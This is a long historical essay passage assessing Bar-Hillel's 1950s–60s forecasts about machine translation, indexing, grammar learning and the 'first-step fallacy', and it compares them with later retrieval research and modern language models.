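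Bar-Hillel listed five things that a good human translator needs: command of the source language, command of the target language, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence, which he admitted was not well understood. A dozen years earlier, he had already ruled out background knowledge and expertise for computers, but thought that command of the two languages was possible and might be enough. People had sometimes translated texts they did not understand without anyone noticing, and he thought scientists might unintentionally leave so many formal clues in their articles that an ingenious program could translate them as well as someone who understood them.

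Bar-Hillel said of the programs of the 1950s, "Well, it could have been so," but it had not turned out that way. He made the stronger claim that the limits of formal methods definitely blocked the way to high-quality translation, but he did not show where those limits lay. He conceded that such methods had often handled things that seemed at first to require understanding.

In the same lecture he explained why he had lost faith in mechanical grammar. Nearly all the groups working on machine translation used grammars that divide a sentence into phrases and then into smaller phrases. Such a grammar needed an astronomical number of rules to describe a real language at all closely. One of the best programs had recently taken twelve minutes to analyse one 35-word sentence, at a commercial price of about $100. Its programmers had since cut the time to about a minute, but a human editor or another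 program still had to choose among the several analyses it produced. Bar-Hillel urged people to try more powerful grammars, such as Noam Chomsky's transformational ones.

Bar-Hillel thought it would be disastrous to extrapolate from machines that improved with practice to machine translation. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers better after learning, and perceptrons, electronic devices for recognizing patterns, did better after training. But the legal moves in checkers are extremely simple, and Samuel had given the computer all of them. He had also spent several years formalizing a good set of strategies, so the training only had to change how the program ranked them. The program never had to discover the rules of checkers, complete a partial set of rules or add a strategy of its own, whereas a machine learning a grammar from texts would have to discover the grammar's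 rules.

McCarthy had said something similar at Teddington. Samuel's program could adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid repeating play that had lost before, but McCarthy thought that no existing or proposed scheme could discover anything as abstract as the "opposition", a principle of checkers strategy. He drew a different conclusion, that researchers should first find a way for machines to represent such ideas.

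Those who hoped that a computer could work out a grammar from large amounts of text called the method induction. Bar-Hillel said that induction in this context was "nothing but a magic word". All attempts to formalize inductive inference had failed, and he considered machines that could perform it even more of a pipe dream than machines that could translate.

An obvious objection was that computers should be able to learn grammar by induction if children can. Children have almost completely mastered the grammar of their language by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. Bar-Hillel answered that evolution had given the child's brain a special structure for language over hundreds of millions of years, so it was not a blank general-purpose computer. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had called this structure the *faculté de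 langage*. Monkeys lack it, and after years of patient teaching they had learned to use only four words with understanding, although Bar-Hillel thought their brains superior to computers in many respects. Computers outdo people at calculation because people know the procedures and can program them, but nobody knew the procedures for learning a language. He concluded that people should forget about teaching computers to construct grammars until someone could give a computer the same starting state as a newborn child, at least functionally.

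This is a good reason not to expect a computer of 1962 to learn grammar from the little that a child hears. It does not show that a machine needs a child's starting state, because a machine might learn in another way from far more text. Bar-Hillel admitted that people knew "close to nothing" about the structure he was appealing to, so he had no basis for ruling out a substitute.

He also said that he had found "careless and irresponsible talk" in artificial intelligence, some of it "close to lunatic". He based this on a close study of one much-publicized scheme for mechanizing problem solving and a less detailed look at the rest of the field. But he neither named the scheme nor quoted anyone, which made the charge hard to answer. There were certainly examples of such talk. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a *Chicago Tribune* report of June 1963 on Frank Rosenblatt, the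 leading advocate of perceptrons. Rosenblatt had announced a machine that would listen to any conversation and type it out like an office secretary, and the newspaper expected it to be working by that fall. By contrast, Dreyfus singled out Samuel for his modesty.

### The first-step fallacy

In 1958 Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that his new programming language might have "paved the way for the first step". By 1966 he had turned this remark into a general criticism of artificial intelligence. The earliest wording of this criticism comes second-hand from Dreyfus, who quotes a talk Bar-Hillel gave to SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, citing "Critique of June 1966 Meeting" in the group's newsletter.

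According to this quotation, people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to believe that the rest only takes technical skill. They reason as if a computer that can do something at all can also do it well. Bar-Hillel thought that the step from not doing something to doing it a little was far smaller than the next step, to doing it well. He found this mistake throughout artificial intelligence. Dreyfus credits him with the phrase "fallacy of the successful first step", shortens it to "first step fallacy", and treats Simon's forecasts as an example.

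The idea is close to the "80% fallacy" that Bar-Hillel had described in machine translation. In translation he could roughly count what remained, such as the words that still had several possible meanings, but nobody has a scale for comparing the step from no chess to bad chess with the step from bad chess to good chess. The second step also isn't always larger. For example, extending a machine that adds two-digit numbers to handle twenty-digit numbers mostly takes more of the same parts. The criticism works better as a point about evidence. A poor performance shows only that a poor performance is possible, and anyone who predicts a good one needs a further reason, such as a record of steady improvement or a clear account of what remains to be done.

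Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel "too generous". He argued that something counts as a first step only if there is some reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. He saw no such reason in the programs that Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the field's leaders, had collected in a 1968 book. Minsky conceded that the programs had narrow ranges of application but called them steps toward ways of handling knowledge. He estimated that great intelligence would take a million facts, while Ross Quillian's program, which Dreyfus considered the most general in the book, held a few hundred. Minsky also admitted that the programs worked best when they had exactly the facts they needed, and that they would "bog down inexorably" as their files grew. Bar-Hillel had raised the same difficulty about the advice taker.

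Bar-Hillel's criticism could hold even if researchers had the right approach and had underestimated how much work remained. Dreyfus suspected that the approach itself was wrong, because he believed that people do not think by storing and retrieving isolated facts. Unlike Bar-Hillel's criticism, Dreyfus's therefore depends on a theory of human thought.

### Papert's lions and Greenblatt's chess program

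Bar-Hillel was due to speak about these fallacies at the first annual symposium of the American Society for Cybernetics, held on 26 and 27 October 1967, but Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, pre-empted him. This account comes from Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), which largely follows Bar-Hillel's side, so Papert might have told it differently.

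Papert spoke the day before Bar-Hillel and told two stories. In one, the psychologist Édouard Claparède advised new teachers to spend three months in a circus, because a trainer who fails to teach a lion a trick can blame only himself. Papert suggested that, likewise, anyone who failed to get a computer to do something within a year or two should not blame the computer. The other was about Richard Greenblatt of MIT, whose chess program, Papert said, played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Greenblatt had succeeded by "taming" the computer, having given up the old idea of letting it learn from its mistakes. Bar-Hillel later complained that Papert never explained what taming was or how it differed from learning.

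Bar-Hillel opened his talk with a sequel to the circus story. A student of Claparède's comes to MIT and gets permission to spend three months in a circus, where he tries to teach the lions chess. They make no progress. He blames himself, as his master taught him, asks for another three months, and tries to teach them something harder, intelligent conversation. On the last night he asks to stay in the cage, and nobody hears from him again. The moral was that some failures are due to the pupil's innate limits. As far as anyone knew, only people could converse intelligently, and nobody knew what enabled them to. Bar-Hillel allowed that if people found out, they might be able to build a computer or write a program that could do it too, at considerable cost. His argument about newborn children had made the same point and the same allowance.

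His prepared example of the first-step fallacy was about chess. A computer that plays the first six or seven moves well will not necessarily play the rest of the game well. He now added that, from what he had heard the day before, he seemed to have been proved wrong. He told the audience he was sad to learn of his blunder but happy that a computer had done better than he expected.

He later went to MIT and got permission to play Greenblatt's program. As Forbes tells it, the program made standard opening moves, each within about a second. On the tenth move Bar-Hillel, fed up with how the game was going, played something no expert would have recommended. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, with a move so bad that he was clearly going to win. He decided that the talk of taming was "bunk and hogwash", and that if anyone had been tamed, it was Greenblatt, who had learned from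 the program's failures how to write a better one.

A single game is weak evidence of how well a program plays, since talented players with two years' experience also make terrible moves. The same program had beaten Dreyfus, who defended his earlier remarks about computer chess as a correct report of the state of the art in 1965. But the game illustrates Bar-Hillel's example, because nine quick moves from standard opening play had revealed very little about how the program would handle an unfamiliar position. Bar-Hillel had not needed to withdraw the example. Even if Papert was right that a computer could play a whole game well, nobody could have known that from its first six or seven moves.

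## How his criticisms and forecasts have fared, 1966–2026

### Translation

In 1962 Bar-Hillel wrote that machine translation, even of scientific and technical texts, would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators. He saw no prospect that computers would revolutionize translation. The evidence supported him for the rest of his life.

ALPAC (1966), the National Academy of Sciences committee set up to examine government spending on machine translation, found that nobody had produced useful translations of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of anyone doing so. The Georgetown group had tried in 1962, after eight years of work, and had to bring in editors. The edited translation took slightly longer than an ordinary human one and cost more. The committee printed samples of the same Russian article on space biology translated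 by four newer systems, one of which rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee found the sentences from the 1954 demonstration more readable than these samples, because the demonstrators had worked with simple or selected text.

The committee also cited a reading test that bears on Bar-Hillel's calculation about a hundred scientists reading one page. He had assumed that machine output doubles reading time. In the test, people reading raw machine output in physics were only 21 per cent slower than people reading a human translation. At that rate, each of his scientists would lose about a minute and a quarter, and all hundred would lose just over two hours. That is roughly the time the machine saved the translator, so little of his argument about time remains. But he had not counted any loss of understanding. The same readers were 10 per cent less accurate, and their comprehension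 was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output helped, but comprehension was still 13 per cent lower in physics and 23 per cent lower in the earth sciences.

Bar-Hillel was right about the economics of post-editing. In an experiment ALPAC commissioned, post-editing took as long as translating from scratch. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine output, against $33 for contract translators, and the average document took 109 days. Computers were more useful as an aid to translators at a German military translation agency in Mannheim. Translators there underlined the technical terms they wanted, and a computer printed a glossary for that text. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 per cent more time on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. This is close to the "judicious and modest use of mechanical aids" that Bar-Hillel had recommended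 in 1962.

Hutchins (*ALPAC*, 1996) writes that ALPAC's verdict ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the field almost shameful. The committee had wanted basic research on language and computers to continue. But the computational linguist Martin Kay wrote in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* (1973) that agencies had since rejected almost every funding application in the area, however modest or sound. He also described an informal experiment by Wallace Sinaiko, who had the Air Force's machines translate the same paper in 1964 and in 1971. The newer system left 2.3 per cent of the words untranslated, compared with 1.2 per cent for the older one. Editors changed about 35 per cent of the words in the newer system's output and worked at 400 words an hour, while human translators working from the Russian managed 450.

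By then Bar-Hillel had softened his standard, though not his forecast. In his 1971 paper, he wrote that the attempt to make machines translate as well as a good human translator had reached a dead end, and that the field was roughly back where it started nineteen years earlier. But he admitted that he had used the term "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that satisfies one reader may not satisfy another, or even the same reader at another time. He called the user the "first and final judge", who must decide how much quality to trade for speed. He wanted researchers to test every program on users immediately. He suggested that a poor translation might become acceptable if the reader could put questions to the computer about it. He even listed low-quality translation with no human help among the substitutes worth investigating.

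He had made this argument about literature searching in 1958, when he said that relevance depends on the user. The variety of users was a reason to doubt machine searching, but it supports the case for machine translation because many readers only want the gist.

Bar-Hillel's prediction that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible turned out to be wrong. Language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, now translate scientific prose fluently between the major languages. They also interpret "pen" as a playpen rather than a writing instrument in his example about John's toy box. Victor Yngve of MIT made a better forecast in a letter that ALPAC printed. He agreed that unedited machine output was useless at the time, and wrote elsewhere that adequate translation would require a machine to "understand" the text. But he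 was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, and said no one could tell how soon people would acquire the necessary knowledge. Bar-Hillel saw much the same obstacle but treated it as permanent, though he had no argument that it was.

In 1960 Bar-Hillel objected to machine translations that read smoothly but give no sign of which sentences are wrong. This warning has become more important as the machines have improved. Readers soon notice an absurd mistranslation such as "maritime piglets". A fluent sentence that drops a "not" from a medical instruction is much harder to catch, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can't catch it.

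### Indexing and searching

Bar-Hillel's forecast that machines would not index or abstract covered a period that ended between 1978 and 1988. He had also designed and rejected a scheme that divided a word's frequency in the document by its average frequency in the language. Well before the forecast period ended, researchers had found a good use for a very similar scheme.

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed what people now call inverse document frequency. She ignored how often a term occurs within a document and counted how many documents in the collection contain it. If *n* of the *N* documents contain a term, its weight is

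f(*N*) − f(*n*) + 1

where f(*x*) is the smallest whole number *m* for which 2ᵐ is at least *x*. In a collection of 200 documents, f(200) is 8. A term found in 90 of them has weight 8 − 7 + 1 = 2, and a term found in only three has weight 8 − 2 + 1 = 7. The machine adds up the weights of all the terms that a document shares with a request, and lists the documents with the highest totals first.

Other researchers were already weighting terms by their frequency within a document, and the two ideas were soon combined. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, gives the product

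weight of term *i* in document *j* = tfᵢⱼ × idfᵢ

where tf is the number of times the term occurs in the document. In the simplest version idf is 1 divided by the number of documents containing the term. The weight is then a frequency in the document divided by a measure of how common the term is elsewhere, which is Bar-Hillel's ratio with a count of documents in place of the average frequency in the language. That substitution also removed a practical difficulty, since a computer can count the documents in its own collection, while nobody had reliable frequencies for a whole language.

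Bar-Hillel's objection about "common cold" also applied to a collection of 200 aeronautics papers that Spärck Jones examined. The word stems for "boundary", "layer" and "flow" occurred in 73, 62 and 144 of them, so each was nearly useless alone, but only 50 papers contained all three. She also tried deleting the most frequent terms from requests. In one collection, this cut the highest achievable recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. Bar-Hillel was therefore right that an index made only of rare words loses documents, but he wrongly assumed that the machine had to choose a few words in advance. It can keep them all, give the common ones a low weight, and combine "common" and "cold" when a request contains both.

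Weighting improved results on all three of her collections by about as much as anyone had achieved with carefully constructed thesauri. But the largest collection contained only 797 documents, and it was not clear whether the improvement would hold for a collection of realistic size.

### The lawyers' search

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for any combination of words, in a large working system. M. E. Maron had been the first author of the 1959 ranking experiment at Ramo-Wooldridge. The collection held almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which lawyers were using to defend a company in a large lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote the requests, and two paralegals turned them into searches, revising each search until the lawyer who wrote the request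 was satisfied that they had found at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then drew samples from the documents that the searches had missed and had the lawyers judge them without knowing where they came from. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, averaged 75 to 79 per cent across the 40 requests they scored, depending on the method of averaging. Recall averaged 20 per cent, which was an upper limit because they had sampled only the parts of the collection where they expected to find relevant documents.

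The reasons for the low recall illustrate Bar-Hillel's distinction between scanning a text and reading it. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but the people involved, some of them possibly to blame, had written about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with someone remarking that they all knew why they were there. In another search, the phrase "trap correction" led to documents that called the same thing the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". The researchers followed this trail for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time. As Bar-Hillel had warned, the users could not tell what they were missing. Most of the documents they saw were useful, so they concluded that the search had gone well.

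Salton replied that Blair and Maron had not compared STAIRS with a system that used human indexers. He made that comparison using earlier tests, including one of Medlars, the National Library of Medicine's search service. Its professional indexers assigned terms from a fixed list.

| System | What the machine searched | Documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | Full text | about 40,000 | 20% | 75–79% |
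| Medlars, narrow searches | Terms assigned by people | over 700,000 | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, average | Terms assigned by people | over 700,000 | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, broad searches | Terms assigned by people | over 700,000 | 89% | 20% |
| NASA | Terms assigned by people | 44,000 | 56% | 74% |
| NASA | Text of titles and abstracts | 44,000 | 78% | 63% |

Narrow Medlars searches did almost exactly as well as STAIRS, so the STAIRS result was not peculiar to machine indexing. The NASA test is the fairest comparison, because both methods used the same 40 requests and collection. Searching the text found many more of the relevant documents, with somewhat lower precision. The table doesn't show that STAIRS could have given the lawyers the recall they needed. In *Assumptions and issues in text-based retrieval*, Sparck Jones (1992) doubted that the STAIRS test had provided properly for sensible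 requests. She concluded from the wider research that human and automatic indexing reached "the same middling level of performance".

Medlars also supplies a failure rate for human indexers, which was missing from Bar-Hillel's standard of 10 per cent. The average search missed 42 per cent of the relevant documents, and indexing contributed to 37 per cent of the misses that the evaluators analysed. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate that human indexing contributed to the loss of about 16 per cent of the relevant documents. This figure counts documents missed by a search rather than documents badly indexed, but it suggests that the human indexers Bar-Hillel wanted to keep could not meet his standard.

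No machine in 1988 could read a paper and decide what mattered in it, which he had said indexing required, but searchers often no longer needed anyone to do that. Lewis and Sparck Jones (1996), in *Natural language processing for information retrieval*, reported that three decades of tests had shown indexing by single words from the text to be at least as good as indexing with controlled vocabularies. More elaborate linguistic analysis had added only small and inconsistent improvements. Typical recall or precision was still only 30 to 60 per cent. Many commercial databases used both text words and controlled vocabularies.

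Bar-Hillel did better on abstracting. Apart from experimental programs confined to narrow subjects, machines in 1988 could still do little more than copy sentences out of a document. Language models now write summaries in new wording, at whatever length the reader asks for, and can explain why a document does or doesn't answer a request. Search systems built on them can match "accident" with "unfortunate situation" because they compare passages by learned similarities of meaning as well as by shared words.

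A language model summarizing a paper can state a result more broadly than the paper did or add a claim the paper doesn't contain, and someone who reads only the summary will not find out. Luhn's extracts could not make these mistakes because every sentence came from the author, though they might leave out the main finding. Bar-Hillel's complaint that nobody had said what would count as a discouraging result is still worth making about a new summarizer.

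### Learning a language from text

Bar-Hillel was most emphatic in dismissing the idea that a machine could learn a grammar from text, but today's language models do something very close to that.

A language model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, it receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A procedure then changes all the numbers slightly, so that the word that actually came next would have been a little more probable. Training repeats these steps over an enormous amount of text. Nobody supplies a rule of grammar, but a network can't predict well without picking up something equivalent. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the next word is much more likely to be "are" than "is". A network that uses only the nearest noun, "cabinet", will get this wrong, and training will favour changes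 that make it take account of "keys".

Background knowledge comes from the same process. Text about toddlers climbing out of pens and about pens running out of ink helps a network predict which words go with which kind of pen. A program that only looked for a nearby word would fail on one of Bar-Hillel's two inkstand sentences, but a modern network also uses word order and the rest of the passage. It works without the universal encyclopedia he ruled out. Its knowledge is incomplete and sometimes wrong, but it can apply that knowledge to sentences it has never seen, including sentences about how many chairs are in a room.

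His question to McCarthy, about how a machine would find the few relevant facts among millions, has a similar answer. The words of the passage determine how strongly each part of what the network has learned affects the next prediction, and there is no file of separate facts to search. The network can still miss something important, but it uses enough of the relevant facts often enough to be useful.

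Bar-Hillel's claim covered only machines built on principles known in 1962, which partly protects him. The perceptrons of his day already learned by adjusting numbers in response to errors, but researchers did not widely adopt a good method for training networks with many layers until the 1980s, and sufficient text and computing power came later still. His more basic mistake was to think that induction would remain a magic word until somebody formalized it. Engineers built machines that generalize from examples without first having a satisfactory theory of why they generalize so well.

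In his argument about children, Bar-Hillel assumed that they hear a few hundred thousand utterances. If that means 300,000 utterances of five words each, the total is 1.5 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a family of language models it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly ten million times as much. Even if Bar-Hillel's figure was a hundred times too low, the ratio is still about a hundred thousand to one.

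His advice to wait for a computer with a newborn's starting state was wrong, because vast amounts of text turned out to be a substitute. But since these models are trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, their success is little evidence of whether children need an inborn structure for language. A better test would restrict a network to the amount of language a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words, and the better entries learn a good deal of English grammar. This is some evidence that a learner needs less inborn structure than Bar-Hillel supposed, though 100 million words is still far more than he allowed a five-year-old.

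### The first-step fallacy against the record

In 2012, Hubert Dreyfus was still citing Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy against people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. He compared them to someone who climbs a hill and takes this as assurance that he will eventually reach the sky. Dreyfus also said there was no reason to think the field was making any progress towards artificial intelligence. This goes further than the fallacy allows, because an early success may be poor evidence that the goal is near without being evidence that it is far away.

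For the tasks Bar-Hillel discussed, the second step did take a long time. Greenblatt's program played respectable amateur chess in 1967, but no computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Translation took even longer, counting from the 1954 demonstration. Dostert and Simon, who predicted success within five or ten years, were badly wrong.

If a step is measured by the time it takes, one recent case reversed what Bar-Hillel said about the first step and the second. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested how often AI agents could complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Anthropic's newest model. Computers had existed for some eighty years before any could do even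 2.5 per cent of such work, and the next 39 percentage points took thirteen months.

Time may be the wrong measure, since AI companies now put far more money and computing into a year's work than the whole field had in the 1960s. The result also doesn't justify the inference he criticized. The figure of 2.5 per cent alone could not show that 41.3 per cent was a year away, because it would have been the same if progress had stopped there.

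The rise also doesn't show how hard the remaining projects are. Bar-Hillel's "80% fallacy" was about the last part of a job, and the index, at 41.3 per cent, hasn't reached that part yet. A client who gave the best agent ten such projects could currently expect about six to fall below a professional's standard.
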